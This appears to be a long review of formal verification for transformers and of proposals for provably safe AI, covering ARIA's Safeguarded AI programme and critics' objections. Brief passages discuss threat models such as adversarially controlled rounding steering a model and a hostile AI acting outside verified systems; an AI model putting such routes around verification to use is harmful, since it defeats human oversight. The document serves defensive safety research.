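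In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues at ETH Zurich presented DeepT, which tracks sets of possible values with zonotopes. A zonotope is a shape that records how values depend on shared sources of uncertainty, so it loses less information than separate intervals. The team verified sentiment classifiers with up to 12 layers, and the average distance over which they proved robustness was up to 28 times larger than with earlier methods. They also proved robustness to replacing any of the words in a long sentence with synonyms, which is closer to what a user would care about. The networks were still small and chose between two answers, and each proof applied to one sentence.

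### Tighter bounds in 2026

Six years after the first method, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, wrote that transformer verification "still remains at a very early stage". Their tool, BuFFeT, improves the limits on products. In the example with q and k, the best upper limit at each point is the smaller of 2q and 2k, which is not linear. But it can be written with a ReLU:

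min(2q, 2k) = 2q − ReLU(2q − 2k)

The tool can then relax this ReLU as α-CROWN does, replacing it with a line of slope α between 0 and 1. This gives

qk ≤ (1 − α)·2q + α·2k

Setting α to 0 or 1 gives back the two original limits, but values in between can be much more useful. Suppose the goal is to prove that qk is never more than q + k, which is true for this range. Either original limit alone would still allow qk to exceed q + k by as much as 2, but α = 1/2 gives exactly the required limit, qk ≤ q + k.

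Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on 1,400 problems involving ten sentiment models, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. It gave tighter bounds than the 2020 method on most of the problems but took longer. Verifying TinyBERT is progress on what Shi and colleagues had considered out of reach, although the model is much smaller than BERT. Liu and colleagues used the 2020 method as the state of the art in their comparison, so the results don't establish how much BuFFeT improves on DeepT.

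Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, found that attention is hard to bound because it multiplies two uncertain quantities, the query and the keys, not because of softmax. An algorithm can find the exact worst case efficiently if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens if the query can vary as well as the keys.

Lists of permitted words turn out to be easy for a single head. Suppose the query is fixed and we want to know whether the head's output, measured along some direction, can exceed r. The output is a weighted average of the values v_j, so it exceeds r exactly when

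e^(s_1)·(v_1 − r) + … + e^(s_n)·(v_n − r) > 0

Each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can choose the worst word for each position separately. For 20 words with five options each, that takes 100 calculations for each r instead of 95 trillion. If the query's own token can change, the verifier repeats the process for each option. This method doesn't extend directly to deeper models. After one layer of attention, the numbers at each position depend on the words at other positions, so the verifier can't choose each word separately when it analyzes later heads.

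Ataei also developed bounds for continuous changes and tested them on all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. They were tighter than the bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. When the permitted change is small, halving it cuts the overestimate in Ataei's bounds to about a quarter. The overestimate in interval bounds only halves, so it stays the same proportion of the possible effect however small the change is.

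These bounds cover only what one head adds to the model's running total, not what the rest of GPT-2 does with it, so they don't guarantee anything about the text GPT-2 produces. But they apply to a real language model as it was trained, whereas most earlier results concerned classifiers built for the experiment.

All of the guarantees described so far are deterministic. Researchers can also apply randomized smoothing to text, but its guarantees are statistical.

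### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

The verifiers above treat a network as a formula and don't analyze what it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to make proofs shorter by first finding out how the model works. They used mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks.

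"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024) reports on 151 trained transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Each model received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are only 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running a model on all of them is a feasible way to prove its accuracy. The average accuracy was 99.92%. Accuracy on this task is a different kind of property from local robustness, because it covers every possible input and the right answer is exactly specified.

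The team found that the models use a simple algorithm. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies whatever it attends to. If the largest number in the list is 40 and the next largest is 35, the 40 gets nearly 500 times as much weight, so the head outputs something very close to 40.

The attention head computes a weighted average, so if the model picks the largest number over several copies of one smaller number, and also over several copies of another, it picks the largest over a mixture of the two. A proof therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which supplies the query) and one other. The number of these cases grows slowly with the length of the list, while the number of possible lists is multiplied by 64 for each number added.

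To shorten the proof further, the team bounded parts of the model separately and checked no combinations of three numbers. They tried 102 strategies in total, and the table lists some of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check only pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
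| The same, without one trick for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with the strongest simplifications | 2 million | 28.3% |

The first step cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the work by a further factor of 16 loses 25 points or more.

The trick in the table addresses a problem that also affects interval arithmetic. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f + g, where both depend on the same number y. Minimizing them separately may use different values of y for f and g, which no real input can do. The trick moves most of g's dependence on y into f before minimizing, so that both use nearly the same y. Here it doubled the guaranteed accuracy with hardly any extra work, but it only helps if someone knows which parts depend strongly on which inputs.

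Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models that fit the explanation better. So understanding the models did make these proofs shorter and stronger. The difficulty came from the parts of the weights that the explanation didn't cover.

### Noise that nobody can explain

The attention scores in these models depend almost entirely on the size of each number. The main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and the rest looks like noise. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and each matrix has its own noise. The team simplified these matrices separately and assumed their errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guaranteed accuracy worthless.

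The same problem arises in a simpler case, the sum of 100 errors that are each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total will usually be between about −10 and 10, but a proof that uses no information about the signs can only show that it is between −100 and 100. Multiplying matrices layer after layer can make this gap far larger.

One can always avoid this problem by doing the full calculation, but then the proof is no longer short. Gross and colleagues suspected that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up. If they are right, better interpretability won't solve the problem for large models, because there would be nothing more to understand. The evidence comes from one kind of single-layer toy model, so this is still a guess, but it suggests that deeper networks are harder to verify.

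*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-ups, by Wilson Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Louis Jaburi and colleagues in 2025, and presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of a model, since a good explanation should make it possible to prove a lot with little work. Wu and colleagues studied small networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof based on their explanation was about three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. This was useful evidence that the explanation was right for those networks, but a threefold speedup is modest for such a small task.

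### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact-proofs project, had already proposed a different response to unexplained noise. In 2022, its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu argued that much successful reasoning relies on a default assumption, the presumption of independence. Unless there is a reason to think two quantities are related, treat them as unrelated:

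average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y)

Mathematicians can estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two without having a proof, and the idea was to reason about neural networks in the same way. A heuristic estimator would take a formula and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess of its value. New arguments could reveal connections and change the guess.

The small network from earlier sections, which outputs ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows how this works. Suppose both inputs are equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want the probability that both ReLUs output more than 1. Each does so with probability 1/8, so the default estimate is 1/64. Then someone points out that x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 − x2 > 1 together imply x1 > 1, which is impossible. The estimate drops to 0, which is correct.

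The default estimate took one multiplication, and for the 100 random errors the same assumption of independence would give a typical total of about 10 instead of a useless limit of 100. But the estimate of 1/64 was wrong because the two ReLUs share their inputs, and the event was in fact impossible. Missing a connection like this could also make a catastrophe look far less likely than it is, and unlike a proof, the estimate doesn't guarantee that every connection has been accounted for.

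Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a good general estimator should have. They found that no existing candidate had them all, and posed constructing one that did as an open problem.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested two ways to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. One modeled the distribution of values inside the network and extrapolated to the rare cases. The other searched for inputs that caused the output, then adjusted the estimate to account for the search. Both did better than sampling random inputs, but the search did best. That is somewhat discouraging for ARC's program, because searching for failures is closer to ordinary testing than to reasoning about the network's internals. Searching may also fail in the cases ARC worries about most, where nobody can find the dangerous inputs in advance.

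### An argument about a 405-billion-parameter model

Worst-case error also came up in the comments on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, doubted that anyone would prove nontrivial bounds for one of the proposed projects, because GPUs can give slightly different results from run to run and number formats vary. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, saw no serious obstacle. He replied that a proof could use intervals guaranteed to contain the result, without predicting it exactly.

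Another commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, answered that for a model such as Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, "interval propagation will blow up massively and result in vacuous bounds". He said one would at least have to assume that rounding errors are random. He pointed out that bounds grow enormously even in tiny models on toy tasks, though he noted that this growth came from imperfections in the weights and not from rounding.

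Omohundro agreed that simple intervals can grow much too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. He said that better methods track these dependencies, that branch and bound can tighten the result, and that advanced AI theorem provers could find the true bound.

The commenter answered that tracking all the connections would take exponential time. The commenter also said that an adversary who could choose the order in which a computer adds up its numbers might be able to steer the model in dangerous ways. In that case the true bound would be bad, and no theorem prover could prove a better one because it would be false.

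The commenter was almost certainly right about plain intervals. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, each extra layer shrank the average distance that intervals could prove safe by a factor of at least 190. The 405-billion-parameter Llama has 126 layers, so even if each layer after the first shrank the distance only tenfold, it would end up 10^125 times smaller. Those experiments tested changes to the input, but rounding errors would grow through the layers in much the same way.

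The same experiments show that Omohundro was also right that better methods than intervals exist. But those methods had reached only small classifiers by 2026, so his optimism about large models depends on future theorem provers. The commenter's claim about adversarial rounding is harder to judge. The same language model does produce different answers on different hardware, since one changed token can alter everything after it. But neither Omohundro nor the commenter offered direct evidence on whether someone who controlled the rounding could cause a chosen, dangerous answer.

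Omohundro eventually conceded that trying to bound the behavior of transformers may not be fruitful. He preferred to require an AI to write a program or a simple controller, with a proof that it is safe. The commenter thought that requiring this for every dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

### No formula for "harmful"

Even if a verifier could handle any language model, its user would still have to specify what to prove. Some statements about language are precise, such as "replacing these words with these synonyms never changes the answer" or "the model never outputs this exact sentence". The second is almost useless for safety, because the model could give the same information in different words. People want to prove something closer to "the model never gives harmful advice", but nobody has a mathematical definition of that.

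Hatfield-Dodds suggested trying to write a safety specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on powerful genetic technologies and on preventing their misuse. The same instructions may be helpful in one laboratory and catastrophic in another, so a rule about the text alone is not enough. The specification would also need to describe who is using the instructions, what they already know and what they will do next.

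In the same discussion, Wei Dai drew on his experience of cryptography, where researchers have often proved a system secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in the definition of security. He noted that refining definitions of much simpler concepts had taken decades, and expected a definition of safe AI to be harder. The comparison seems fair, since cryptographers at least start with a reasonably clear idea of what an attacker should be unable to do.

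The specification could be a second model that recognizes harmful text, much as Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, but the developer would then have to verify two large networks together.

The developer could instead write the rules in ordinary language and have the AI check that it understands them. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, studied a simplified version of this. Suppose an AI must be helpful, honest and protective of privacy, and each term has two possible meanings. "Helpful" might mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests, "honest" might mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting mistakes, and "privacy" might mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. In Young's example, doing what users ask requires recording the conversation, and correcting their mistakes requires putting their interests first,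 which leaves five of the eight combinations consistent.

With n terms there are 2^n combinations of meanings, and Young proved that deciding whether any of them is consistent is NP-complete. He concluded that an AI that answers quickly cannot have checked its interpretation completely. That overstates the result, because NP-completeness concerns only the hardest cases, and ordinary solvers would handle 30 terms almost instantly. The bigger obstacle is that Young's problem starts with a complete list of meanings and conflicts, which nobody has for a real set of rules. Finding a consistent interpretation also wouldn't show that it is the right one.

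### Proving a small part of a large system

Some systems can avoid the problems of model size and missing specifications. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's control system in two. A large model takes in camera images and instructions, such as which part of a room to go to, and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors, such as the distance to obstacles in 11 directions, and selects the final action.

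The team verifies only the small network. A typical specification is that the robot does not move forward if an obstacle is close in front of it. This must hold for every possible list of numbers from the large model, even if that model has misinterpreted the instruction or detected an open door that isn't there. For indoor navigation, the small network has about 2,000 parameters, fewer than the collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex verified in 2017.

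Training doesn't make the small network safe everywhere, so before deployment the verifier divides the network's possible inputs into those where it certifies the network's choices and those where it doesn't. For the uncertified inputs, a separate program called a shield checks each action while the robot is running and replaces any unsafe one. Corsi and colleagues reported that the shield rarely intervened and that no safety violations occurred in any of their three simulated environments. They also transferred the indoor system to a real robot without retraining it.

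The guarantee is statistical because the verifier estimates the safe region from samples. With a chosen level of confidence, at most a small share ρ of the certified region is unsafe. But a robot doesn't visit all situations equally often. If ρ is 0.1% and the robot spends up to 50 times as long in some situations as it would if it visited them all evenly, the proof only limits unsafe actions to 5% of the time. The proof also depends on the sensors, so a robot that cannot detect a glass door may hit it while satisfying the specification.

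This design works because a collision is easy to define by distance, and the robot's instruments measure distance directly. It could extend to other systems where a few reliable measurements determine what is safe, such as drug dosing or reactor temperature control. A chatbot has no instrument that measures whether a paragraph would help someone make a weapon. Its safety module would have to understand the paragraph, and a network able to do that would be too large to verify.

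## Proposals for provably safe AI and their critics, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, when nobody could prove a useful property of a whole language model, researchers began proposing ways to make far more powerful AI provably safe. Most of the proposals relied on proofs about something simpler, such as a program that an AI writes or a network that developers train specially for verification, so they did not need verification to catch up with the largest networks.

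### Proof-carrying code

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that people could control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, by running only systems proven to meet stated requirements. They wrote, without giving a date, that this would "soon be technically feasible" because AI was getting better at finding proofs and researchers were getting better at understanding networks.

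They expected that powerful proved systems would generally not be neural networks, because the workings of language models looked "far too messy" for easy verification. They wanted proof-carrying code instead, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Early versions proved fairly simple properties, such as that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to prove much richer ones:

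1. A neural network learns to do a task, and so discovers an algorithm.
2. People write the specification, with help from AI.
3. AI rewrites the algorithm as ordinary code.
4. AI searches for a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the hardware refuses to run any code that fails.

The new route could avoid a problem with the transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers, where noise in the weights limited what short proofs could guarantee. AI would work out that the network computes a maximum and write a few lines of code that do the same. A short proof would then cover every input, and the noise would not matter because nobody would run the network.

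Tegmark and Omohundro expected the code to perform at least as well as the network. Networks are good at learning because training can improve them through many small adjustments. The two argued that this advantage disappears once training ends, and that ordinary code can then run just as efficiently. That is clearly true for finding a maximum, but it is a much bigger assumption for a language model, since nobody seems to have extracted a program of comparable ability from one.

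They described two ways to do the rewriting. An AI could write down what it knows, as a physicist writes down a law of motion, or a second AI could study the first one's weights. They conceded that the first way might require AGI, and that some researchers think that would be too late.

The case for the checking step is stronger. Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is quick. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has only about 300 lines of code. People can inspect a program that short, and they don't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

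Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make the search for proofs easier by splitting them into parts. If each symbol has two possible values, a proof of 40 symbols has about 1.1 trillion candidates, while two separate proofs of 20 symbols have about 2 million in total. This works only if the AI finds a good place to split the proof.

The proposal also included proof checks in physical devices. A DNA synthesizer would not operate without a proof of safety, and the chips that run AI would reject uncertified programs. This part attracted much of the criticism.

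### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro called their approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They based this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reasoned that because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, which a sufficiently capable adversary might find.

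The reasoning holds in principle, because one can prove any true property of a finite system by checking every state. But the proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

Peter McCluskey made a similar point about the paper online soon after it appeared. He thought the argument seemed reasonable if people had unlimited computing power and specified exactly the safety properties they needed. A safe system could lack a proof because the specified properties were too strict, or a dangerous one could have a proof because they were too weak.

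### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) put this and several other proposals into a common framework. Some of its 17 authors knew firsthand how hard verification is. Clark Barrett had helped build Reluplex, Sanjit Seshia had warned about scale in 2016, and Christian Szegedy had led the 2013 work on adversarial examples.

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

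Verifying that a drone will never hit anyone requires a world model, because the same motor command may be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Local robustness doesn't require one, since it concerns only a network's inputs and outputs. The world model also has to represent uncertainty. For example, it might give the probability that a motor fails but only list the ways a pedestrian might move, because nobody knows how likely each movement is. The guarantee then has to hold for every listed movement.

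Dalrymple and colleagues rated possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide:

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: logical formulas that use neural networks to recognize some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
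| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof that people can read and check |

They wrote that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left unchecked. At level 9, it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and an ordinary proof counts as a bound of zero. A local robustness proof from α,β-CROWN would therefore seem to reach level 9. Its specification would reach only about level 3 on the specification scale, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties, so the proof would not show that the system is safe overall.

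Dalrymple and colleagues did not predict that verifiers would handle frontier models by a particular date. They acknowledged that proving even simple properties of ordinary software took highly specialized work, and they listed verification at scale as a difficult open problem. Their suggestions for neural networks included replacing a network with a simpler abstraction or with ordinary code, and dividing a proof among a system's components. They also hoped that AI would soon automate much of the work of formalizing and proving statements.

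Their framework also allows a verifier to check an AI's output, such as a plan or a program, instead of the AI itself, so the size of the network hardly matters. But somebody still has to model what the output will do in the world, and the check has to be fast enough to be useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues argued that a world model can be much simpler than a system that acts well in that world. For instance, the rules of chess are short, but a program that plays chess well is complicated. The argument is good for chess, and probably for aircraft, where engineers know most of the rules, but it is weaker for systems that deal with people. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that formalizing "never gives harmful advice" for a chatbot would require a very detailed world model.

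### What ARIA set out to show

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that supports ambitious research, funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme had a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA (2025), and its first director was David Dalrymple.

In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*, Dalrymple (2023) wrote that formal methods were increasingly applicable to neural networks, including some with more than 100 million parameters, and cited the annual verification competition. This was correct, since the competition included VGG-16, a network of that size, though some of the VGG-16 tasks let only a single pixel change. He also wrote that verifying fully general AI "may be impossible", and suggested using such AI to develop specifications and certifiable solutions for particular tasks.

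The plan, which Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, first published that February, centered on a "gatekeeper". AI would help people build a world model and a specification, and people would audit every change to them. Developers would then adapt a frontier model, for example by retraining or shrinking it, until another AI could prove that

for every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe outcome ≤ p

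This guarantee covers an infinite set of conditions, whereas an ordinary safety evaluation estimates how often a model misbehaves on a finite list of prompts. In one example, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing.

This plan depended more on neural network verification than Tegmark and Omohundro's did, because the deployed system could itself be a neural network. It extended the idea behind certified training from small changes in images to the physical effects of a controller.

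Dalrymple set the programme three goals, each meant to answer a common doubt:

- To show that people can specify safety in the real world, it would build a tool that experts without mathematical training could use to model systems such as power grids.
- To show that certified AI can compete, it would train a controller with proved limits on its probability of failure that also performed better than uncertified alternatives, at least in simulation.
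- To show that people would use such AI, it would get an organization to run it in real operations.

ARIA wanted the programme to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The candidates included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains.

Dalrymple's most ambitious hope was to persuade the world that it could get through the most dangerous period of AI development using powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He thought countries and companies might agree to this if it took less than 15 years and preserved more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

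In August 2024, a revised version of *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) widened the guarantees that the programme would consider to include estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. These correspond to verifier levels 7 to 9. Level 7 is below the minimum that Dalrymple and colleagues had given for strong guarantees three months earlier, because nobody can tell how wrong a level 7 estimate is when the computation stops.

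### ARIA's change of course

ARIA planned to fund the machine-learning part through a single £18 million grant, with applications due on October 1, 2025 (ARIA, 2025). It abandoned the selection shortly before that deadline. In an interview that November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would arrive without a dedicated team.

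He now wanted to build a broader set of tools for modeling and proof, which AI companies could also use to train their models. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

Nora Ammann later took over as director. Her new plan, published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moved the £18 million to tools. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely", so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. It would start with cybersecurity and later move into areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

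Work on other applications has continued. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. This work advances world models but has not yet produced a certified controller.

The new plan still has a place for neural networks. Ammann wrote that directly proving that a network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and proposed using neural certificates. The idea comes from Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles down without anyone having to simulate it. Suppose a system's state x halves at every step, and let

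V(x) = x²

Each step cuts V to a quarter of its previous value, so the state must approach zero from any starting point. For a complicated system, AI can train a network to serve as V, and a checker only has to confirm that V always falls, which is much easier than finding V. But the checker has to cover every state, so if V or the controller is a neural network, the check becomes a neural network verification problem and gets harder as the networks grow.

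ARIA changed course because AI was progressing rapidly and international agreement looked unlikely. It did not report a failed attempt to turn a frontier model into a verifiable controller, so the original idea is still untested, and the programme is now less likely to test it before funding ends. A verified firewall would be useful, but it is ordinary software and would provide little evidence about verifying trained networks.

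### Objections about network size

Even a verifier that could instantly prove any true property of any neural network would resolve only some of the critics' objections.

The objection it would answer most directly came from *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024). Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software testing tool with about a million users and likes formal verification, but thinks its advocates promise too much. He called model weights "completely intractable to reason about" and said even a model with a few billion parameters was far too large for existing tools to verify usefully.

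The competition results support him. He also said proofs are irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. That goes too far, since some verifiers already allow for rounding.

McCluskey was pessimistic about proofs for anything more powerful than GPT-4, even if someone first translated the network into ordinary software. He called this an intuition and said he had no strong argument for it. He still thought researchers should try, and gave the whole strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world agreed to require it.

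Nobody has tested McCluskey's intuition, because nobody has translated a model like GPT-4 into ordinary software. GPT-4 was much too high a limit for direct proofs about networks, which still could not cover even GPT-2 as a whole in late 2026.

Steve Omohundro generally answered objections about scale by arguing that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. This has worked for software, and certified training applies the same idea to networks, though it makes them less accurate.

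Hatfield-Dodds doubted that ordinary software could match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, developers will keep running networks for those tasks, and the risks from those networks will remain. He also doubted that people could stay safe by using AI only to build verified tools. Anyone could turn an AI tool into an agent by writing a short loop that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out.

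### Objections about specifications and world models

Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection would stand even with a perfect verifier. He argued that Guaranteed Safe AI had not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to a similar objection, that the world may be too complex to model. One reply was that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

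(1 − ε)^n

This is a sensible way to handle errors, but they add up quickly. If ε is 1 in 1,000, a perfect proof covering about 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% probability of safety. Raising that to 99% requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000. Guarantees that cover shorter periods help. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested verifying a system for a limited period and shutting it down safely if it doesn't pass the next check.

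They also argued that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. I find this less convincing. An attacker needs only one plan to work, so a safety proof has to cover every plan, including those that exploit something the model leaves out.

Proponents' best reply was that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, the proof for the vancomycin controller from Sirman and colleagues holds only for a simplified model of the body, but doctors can examine that model and point out what it omits, which they could not do with a network's weights. Moving the problem from the network to the world model can therefore make it easier to work on, though someone still has to solve it.

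### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against the proposals in 2024. He argued that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof can cover only an approximation of the physical world. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could show that the code was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cited an estimate that about 80% of the risk in Mars missions comes from sources other than software.

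He also argued that proving a DNA synthesizer never makes anything harmful would require predicting how any new virus affects a human body over several years. He noted that a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need detailed starting data. Researchers at Google had recently mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

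One defender replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which mentions synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a synthesizer seems much easier to build, since it could check each order against a list of known dangerous sequences, although it would miss any that were not on the list.

But proponents did make the stronger claim that Dickson criticized. Dalrymple and colleagues also described an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans". Dickson's objection is strong against both proposals. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro's goal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

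Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that proofs don't always require simulation. For example, the total energy E of a frictionless mass on a spring never changes. If k is the stiffness of the spring, the mass can never move further from its resting point than

√(2E/k)

This one line covers all future time. Other commenters doubted that anything as complicated as a brain has such convenient laws, and pointed out that scientists usually need experiments to find the right approximations. Each side seems right about different systems, because engineers can often design a machine to obey simple laws but can't redesign the people and viruses around it.

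Another reply to Dickson was that Guaranteed Safe AI requires a limit on the probability of failure, not perfection. Dickson answered that even a 1% failure rate would be of little interest for a machine that could make a bioweapon. The arithmetic supports him, since an attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the limit of 1 in 10,000 in ARIA's example, that chance would fall to about 1%. But such a limit protects against a clever attacker only if it holds for every input the attacker might choose, which is much harder to prove than a low average failure rate.

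### What should the rules cover?

Harmlessness is hard to specify formally, even in a purely digital world. One commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a description of every system the program might reach.

Omohundro said that he had the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure against attack, not proving that an AI always behaves safely. A requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials is quite feasible to specify, and a proof that the computer meets it would hold however intelligent the attacker was, as long as the computer worked as described. Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could still act outside the protected systems.

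He also thought that coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that people could start from existing rules, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. These rules are a basis for a specification, but they were written for people, who can interpret unclear rules using common sense that a proof checker lacks.

### Connecting a proof to a real machine

Dickson pointed out that even with the right specification and a correct proof, a buyer would still need to know that their machine is the one the proof describes, without defects or hidden changes. This is even harder to know about a chatbot, because users can't see which system is answering them. He concluded that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections.

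Tegmark and Omohundro had recognized part of this problem and listed tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the challenges for researchers. They suggested devices that erase their cryptographic keys when tampered with. In 2026, Ammann still considered it an open problem how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question.

McCluskey also noticed that if chips run only programs with safety proofs, developers cannot easily train new neural networks, because training means running a network that nobody has verified. They might get around this by proving that nothing can leave the training computer until it passes the safety check. But then they could not experiment with a network that failed the check, which would make it harder to find out why it failed. McCluskey guessed that if insurers demanded safety proofs for advanced chips, AI progress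 would pause for one to ten years.

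## AI-written proofs and the forecasts due by 2026

Most proposals for provably safe AI relied on AI becoming good at writing proofs. Supporters made several predictions about this in 2023 and 2024, most of which can now be scored. AI did learn to write very long proofs about mathematics and ordinary programs, but so far this has helped little with proofs about neural networks.

### What supporters predicted

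Tegmark made the earliest of these predictions in December 2023, when he said in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that AI would revolutionize formal verification and the automatic writing of programs. He didn't say when this would happen. He also described a small demonstration in which he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, then used an automated method to analyze the network and produce Python code for the same task. They used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

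Addition is a good example of why programs can be easy to prove things about. The usual method works through the digits from right to left. At each position it adds the two digits a and b to the carry c, writes down a digit d and passes on a new carry c′, so that

a + b + c = d + 2c′

In binary, a, b and c have only eight possible combinations, so the proof takes only a few lines. If the equation holds for all eight, each step preserves the total, and the final answer is right however long the numbers are.

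In August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* that many researchers thought that in "about two years" AI would prove theorems at the level of people with PhDs. They also wrote that in two years an AI tool might turn a specification into verified software in an afternoon. They sketched a hopeful scenario for 2025 in which people adapt Meta's Llama 4 model to write verified software and hardware, organizations use it to replace their existing code, and the world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". They offered this scenario as a possibility, so it shouldn't be scored as a firm forecast, but it shows how fast they thought change could come.

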